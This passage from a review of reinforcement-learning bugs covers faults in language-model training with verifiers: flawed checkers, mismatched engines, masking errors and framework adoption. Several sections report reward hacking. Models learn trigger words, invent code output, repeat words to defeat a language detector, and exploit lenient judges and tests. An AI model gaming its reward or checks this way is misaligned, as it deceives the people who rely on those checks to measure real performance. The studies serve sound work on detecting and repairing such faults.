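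The tests also draw repeatedly on the same faults. DRLinter's rules and its test programs came from the same collection of posts. Six of RLExplorer's 11 test programs appear in the list that Nikanjam and colleagues used to prepare DRLinter's tests. Zhang and colleagues made 53 of their 56 faulty versions by inserting types of fault from the 2021 taxonomy, and the other three contained a bug from a real library's history. RLMutation also took some of its operators from that taxonomy, which is based on only 27 faults. Good results from several tools are therefore not independent evidence that any of them would find a new kind of fault.

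According to *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026), researchers who train tools to recognise faults in ordinary deep learning programs rarely report how those tools perform on programs outside the training data. DRLinter and RLExplorer use hand-written rules instead, but their designers can also fit rules and limits too closely to familiar examples.

None of the evaluations includes a reward function with a loophole or a simulator with the wrong physics, though both are important faults. µPRL's only implemented operator from the reward category changes the discount factor. Gou and Lu's step ledger cannot reveal a loophole or wrong physics either.

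A fairer test would use faults that were not used to design the tool, include correct programs to measure false alarms, and repeat every run with several seeds. The deep-learning study has 5,542 training records with inserted faults, from 38 real programs. When Bouchoucha and colleagues built RLExplorer, they found no existing collection of reproducible faulty DRL programs, and their own search produced 11.

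## The same faults in the training of language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make language models better at mathematics, programming and the use of tools. When a program checks the model's answers, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and the program the verifier. Because the verifier serves as the reward function, the model learns whatever the verifier rewards, and a mistake in the verifier has the same effect as any other reward fault.

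*RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training loop in the usual terms of states and actions. Each token, a word or piece of a word, is one action.

| Part | Control task | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| State | Joint angles and speeds | The prompt and the text so far |
| Action | A motor command | The next token |
| Environment | A simulator | The prompt and any tools the model can call |
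| Reward | A hand-written formula | A verifier, a trained reward model, or another language model acting as judge |
| Episode | One run of the task | One response, including any tool calls |

Many RLVR programs use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the program compares each response's reward r with the group:

advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

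If the verifier accepts one response out of four, that response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If it accepts all four or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Which faults carry over

GRPO has no value function, so it avoids faults in target networks, one-step targets and Q-value outputs. Some of these faults can occur in PPO, which has a value function. GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage, so there is no discount factor to get wrong. A missing reset matters less because each response starts from a fresh prompt, although a tool could still hold files from an earlier attempt.

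Exploration faults also occur in the training of language models. A language model explores by drawing tokens at random from its predicted probabilities. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (2026) describes how vLLM, a popular engine for generating text, silently set the randomness to zero when a program asked for only one response per prompt. In another of Verma's runs, a model learning to repair software lost nearly all its variety within 30 steps, as its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and its responses became identical.

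The maximum length of a response is the counterpart of a time limit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that penalising responses that hit the limit adds noise to the reward. Leaving those responses out of the loss helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

Old data can also cause problems without a replay buffer. Some programs save time by generating text with an earlier version of the model while training continues. Zhou and colleagues tried this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A lag of up to eight versions cut training from 52 to 34 hours, and the score on the Math500 test hardly changed (84.7% against 84.4%). With a lag of up to 16 versions, the score was 82.6%, but two other mathematics tests showed no such drop, so it may be due to chance.

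### A checker that reads the first number

Suppose the question is "What is 17 + 26?" and the verifier compares the first number in the response with the correct answer, 43.

| Response | Correct? | First number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 26 = 43 | Yes | 17 | 0 | −1 |
| 43 | Yes | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| 43, or rather 44. Final answer: 44 | No | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| 17 + 26 = 42 | No | 17 | 0 | −1 |

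Training on these advantages teaches the model to write a number before working through the problem. It may still get simple sums right that way, but on a problem with several steps it has to guess, and it gets no reward for correcting the guess later.

This is one of 11 verifier bugs that Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, implemented and tested:

| Type of answer | What the faulty verifier does |
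|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reads the first number; accepts an answer not marked as final; ignores contradictory final answers; accepts nearby values |
| Tool calls in JSON, a data format | Checks only that the required fields exist; ignores extra fields; ignores duplicate fields; picks a valid call out of surrounding text |
| Code | Runs only the tests the model can see; accepts printed text in place of a returned value; has no time limit |

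Ray generated responses designed to trigger these bugs and compared each faulty verifier with a stricter one. The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the incorrect mathematics answers, 87% of the incorrect tool calls and 56% of the incorrect programs, while the stricter ones accepted none. Because the responses were designed to trigger the bugs, these percentages don't predict how often the faulty verifiers would accept an ordinary model's mistakes.

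Ray tested the effect of optimising against such a verifier, using a simple policy-gradient learner that chose among fixed response templates. With the faulty mathematics verifier, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 17% of the chosen responses were correct by the strict standard. With the strict verifier, both figures were 91%. Results were similar for tool calls and for a second method that kept high-scoring templates and varied them.

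In a separate test, random search found a response that exploited the faulty verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials for mathematics and 98 of 100 for tool calls. It succeeded so quickly because exploits were common in the pool. If 87% of the templates work, two random picks have a 98% chance of including at least one that works. Ray did not train a language model, so how quickly one would find the same bugs is unknown.

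The repairs are more directly useful. In mathematics, requiring a marked final answer cut the number of wrong answers accepted from 100 to 28 out of 120. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, but then tightening the numerical tolerance removed the remaining 28. For tool calls, checking argument values helped most.

Ray also tried existing software. The library math-verify accepted 10 of 60 incorrect answers, all of which mentioned the right value without giving it as the final answer. A verifier built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76% of the responses, while math-verify could read 90%. A verifier can therefore look more accurate simply because it can read fewer answers.

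### Errors in verifiers that people use

Gupta and Joshi collected error rates for working verifiers. Rule-based checkers of mathematics answers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, mostly written in an unexpected notation, format or language. Four configurations of common checkers accepted from 54% to 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

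Tests of code tend to err by accepting incorrect solutions. In 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, an attacker allowed repeated attempts found an incorrect repair that passed the tests. Language models used as judges are also too lenient. On the MATH-500 test, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none.

### Why the error rate does not predict the damage

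If errors strike at random, a simple formula describes their effect:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is a correct response's chance of earning the reward minus an incorrect response's chance. If a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, J is 0.7, and learning should run at about 70% of its normal speed. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero the model learns to give incorrect responses. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that fits this well. With rewards flipped for 40% of questions, a model still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But another model collapsed when rewards were flipped for only 30% of questions, although J was 0.4.

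Errors that depend on what the model writes are harder to predict. In the first-number example, the verifier accepts one of two wrong answers and rejects one of two right ones, so J is 0. The model still learns to put a number first.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors with two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums with several decimal numbers. With a correct verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. The researchers then added one type of error at a time.

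| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalled at a lower level |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapsed to nearly zero |

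The two trigger words had different effects because the models learned a way of answering along with each word. With "Certainly", a model put the word at the start and carried on with mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it wrote code, made up the output and gave that as its answer. Egashira and colleagues capture the difference with what they call conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would have had under a correct verifier. A common trigger with a negative value leads to collapse, and one with a positive value leads to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value usually faded before the model could exploit them.

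An error rate measured before training can therefore be very misleading. Suppose 1% of wrong answers contain the trigger when training starts, so J is 0.99. If the model later uses the trigger in every response, the verifier accepts everything and J falls to 0. A smaller range of errors can also do more harm. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted mistakes by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, but the models ended up worse than when near misses on both sides were accepted. They suggest that accepting errors on only one side pushed the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

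The models also sometimes found ways to avoid wrong rejections. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo still answered in English but repeated words until the language detector failed to recognise the text as English.

Using a correct verifier on one step in ten mostly rescued the runs that had stalled. The collapsing runs needed it on every second step, and the trigger usually remained in the responses. The experiments used small models on a single arithmetic task with planted errors, but Gupta and Joshi describe similar collapses with real judges. In one case, 94% of a model's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge rewarded.

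### When two engines disagree about the same model

Most RLVR programs use one engine to generate text and another to train, and they have to copy the updated weights to the generation engine after every training step. Verma lists a fault in the framework TRL in which this copy failed after the generation engine had entered a memory-saving sleep mode. The engine kept generating text with the old weights, the reward did not change, and no warning appeared.

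The engines can also disagree when their weights are identical, because they round numbers and order their sums differently. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the disagreement over a token as a ratio:

k = probability in the training engine ÷ probability in the generation engine

A perfect match gives k = 1. The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks the model uses. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports tokens with a probability above 0.4 in one engine and 0.01 in the other, which makes k less than 0.025. The other tokens in the same response differed by about 0.001 on average. One or a few badly mismatched tokens often cause a whole response to collapse.

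*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested whether disagreement between the probabilities of the generation and training engines can ruin training on its own. It introduced VeXact, a generation engine whose probabilities exactly match the training engine's, and compared it with vLLM.

| Model and algorithm | With vLLM | With VeXact |
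|---|---|---|
| 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient method) | Training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 after step 280 | Rose to 0.75 |
| 1.7-billion-parameter model, GRPO, old probabilities from the training engine | Fell from about 0.87 to 0.40, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero | Stayed around 0.93 |
| The same, old probabilities from the generation engine | Fell to about 0.4 | Stayed around 0.93 |

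GRPO, like PPO, divides each token's new probability by its old one. Taking the old probability from either the training engine or the generation engine left the problem unsolved. The training engine's value is not the probability with which the model actually chose the token. The generation engine's value is, but the update still improves the model as the training engine computes it. VeXact also did better in runs with two other seeds and another model family, although all the tasks were mathematical.

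Developers could easily miss the cause. In the run that used the training engine's old probabilities, a standard measure of how far the policy had moved looked normal for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. Comparing the two engines' probabilities token by token is a more direct check, similar to the step ledger that Gou and Lu keep for boundary faults in control tasks. With both probabilities, developers can also correct for the gap. Capping large values of k and discarding responses with too much total disagreement brought vLLM's results close to VeXact's.

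Attempts to save memory or time can widen the gap. Verma generated text with weights compressed to four bits and found that 18.6% of the token ratios fell outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so the training code clipped those tokens. The compressed model was also about 5% slower. But lower precision is not always a fault. Zhou and colleagues describe two production runs of 235-billion-parameter models that generated text with eight-bit weights, though they do not report how closely the engines agreed.

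### Wrong tokens and missing rewards

A training program needs a mask that marks which tokens the model generated. Responses in a batch have different lengths, so the program pads the shorter ones. Verma describes a fault in the framework verl that left padding in the loss whenever a response had no end marker. If a 300-token response is padded to 1,000 tokens, 70% of its positions that the program trains on are padding. The fault raises no error and also distorts the averages for the rest of the batch.

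The mask also has to exclude text that came from a tool. Suppose the model writes a 50-token search query and receives 950 tokens of results. If the program trains on everything, 95% of the tokens in the update are text that the model only read, and the model learns to imitate search results. This would be like treating sensor readings as actions in a control task.

A missing reward can cause training to penalize a correct response. According to Verma, some frameworks assign a reward of zero when the reward function returns nothing. Suppose a model writes four correct answers, but the verifier times out on the fourth and returns nothing. The rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the fourth answer gets an advantage of −1.73, and training makes it less likely. If the verifier fails on all four, the advantages are zero and the reward curve stays flat. Verma recommends stopping the program during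 development whenever a reward is not a number.

### Six causes of failed runs

Verma sorts the reasons why a run disappoints into six groups and suggests checking all of them before changing the algorithm's settings.

| Cause | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| Data | The untrained model solves almost none or almost all of the problems |
| Reward | The training reward rises while performance on the task falls |
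| Evaluation or reporting | The gain is no larger than the variation between seeds |
| Connections between software components | The reward stays flat and there is no error |
| Infrastructure | A healthy run dies after hours, for example because the disk is full |
| Configuration | The run crashes at once |

The first cause follows from how GRPO works. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes eight responses, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the program learns nothing from them. Verma finds reinforcement learning most useful on problems the model already solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

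The list comes from Verma's own runs, mostly on one or a few graphics processors, and Verma does not report how often each cause occurred. It is a sensible order for debugging, but it does not rank the causes by frequency. Verma also goes too far in claiming that almost nothing people blame on the algorithm is the algorithm's fault. In the run whose entropy collapsed, Verma traced the problem to the clipping rule, which is part of the algorithm, and fixed it by replacing that rule.

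The collapsed run was the first of six on the same kind of task. The second added the repair, which stabilized the entropy, but the reward then declined because of a bias related to response length. Correcting this bias produced the first steady improvement, but the training used too few problems. With more problems, training collapsed late because the learning rate never fell. The sixth run was stable but stopped improving, which Verma attributes to tasks too hard for a 14-billion-parameter model. A developer who judged each repair only by the final score would have rejected several that worked.

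### How new methods enter the frameworks

Most developers get these algorithms from shared frameworks, so the way a framework accepts code affects all its users. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) followed seven open-source frameworks, including verl, TRL and OpenRLHF, up to October 2026. Of 1,598 papers that proposed a general training method, only 37 reached at least one framework. Among those that did, the median time from a paper's first version to the code was 30 days.

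Pan read the discussions of 88 accepted code changes that added recent methods. Someone other than the proposer raised a concern in 60 of them, most often about the design (50) or about tests and documentation (39). In 41 cases, a concern was still open when the change was accepted. Only 26 discussions included any training results. Contributors may have run tests without posting them, so the missing results don't show that the other methods were faulty. But a silent fault can pass a code review, and a training run is one of the few ways to notice it. NeMo-RL's developers removed their first version of one method a day after adding it and restored it four days later with corrected tests.

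Users seldom report training failures in public. Pan found such reports in 48 of 7,075 discussions opened since January 2025. In 23 of the 48, users said training had collapsed or diverged but named no cause. In another 12, they named a mismatch between the generation and training engines. Nobody reported a sparse reward, although 218 of the proposed methods address that problem. Pan searched by keyword and treats these figures as minimums.

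### Whether the earlier taxonomies cover these faults

The taxonomies of 2021 and 2024 cover the faults that language-model training shares with control tasks. The 2024 taxonomy includes missing exploration, a poor entropy setting and a reward that comes too rarely. The failure of weights to reach the generation engine resembles the "wrong network update" fault in both.

Verifier bugs fit the taxonomies less well. Thomas and colleagues have a category for reward functions, but its examples concern how the reward is designed, such as its balance and scale. A checker can read the wrong number even when the reward is well designed. Neither taxonomy has a natural place for two engines that produce different results from the same weights. This is unsurprising for the 2024 taxonomy, since all its GitHub material came from projects using Stable-Baselines3, where the same network both acts and learns.

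Only some of the new faults are specific to reinforcement learning. Including padding or tool output in the loss can also spoil ordinary training on example conversations, so both faults belong with the neural-network faults. A disagreement between engines, however, matters only when a model is trained on text it has just produced.

No systematic study of faults in the reinforcement-learning frameworks for language models seems to exist yet, and the nearest studies cover related software. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) examined DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which spread large models over many processors. Crashes were among the most common symptoms, and frequent root causes included misused functions and configuration errors. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) analysed 313 bug fixes in two language-model libraries and found that existing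 tests had missed most of the bugs, partly because the tests lacked adequate checks for wrong results.

Researchers could build a taxonomy for the newer frameworks from the frameworks' public records, but Pan's 48 failure reports would not be enough, since almost half give no cause. The other 600 discussions that matched Pan's keywords may be a better source, because many report bugs. Most verifiers would need a separate search, because developers often write them for their own tasks.
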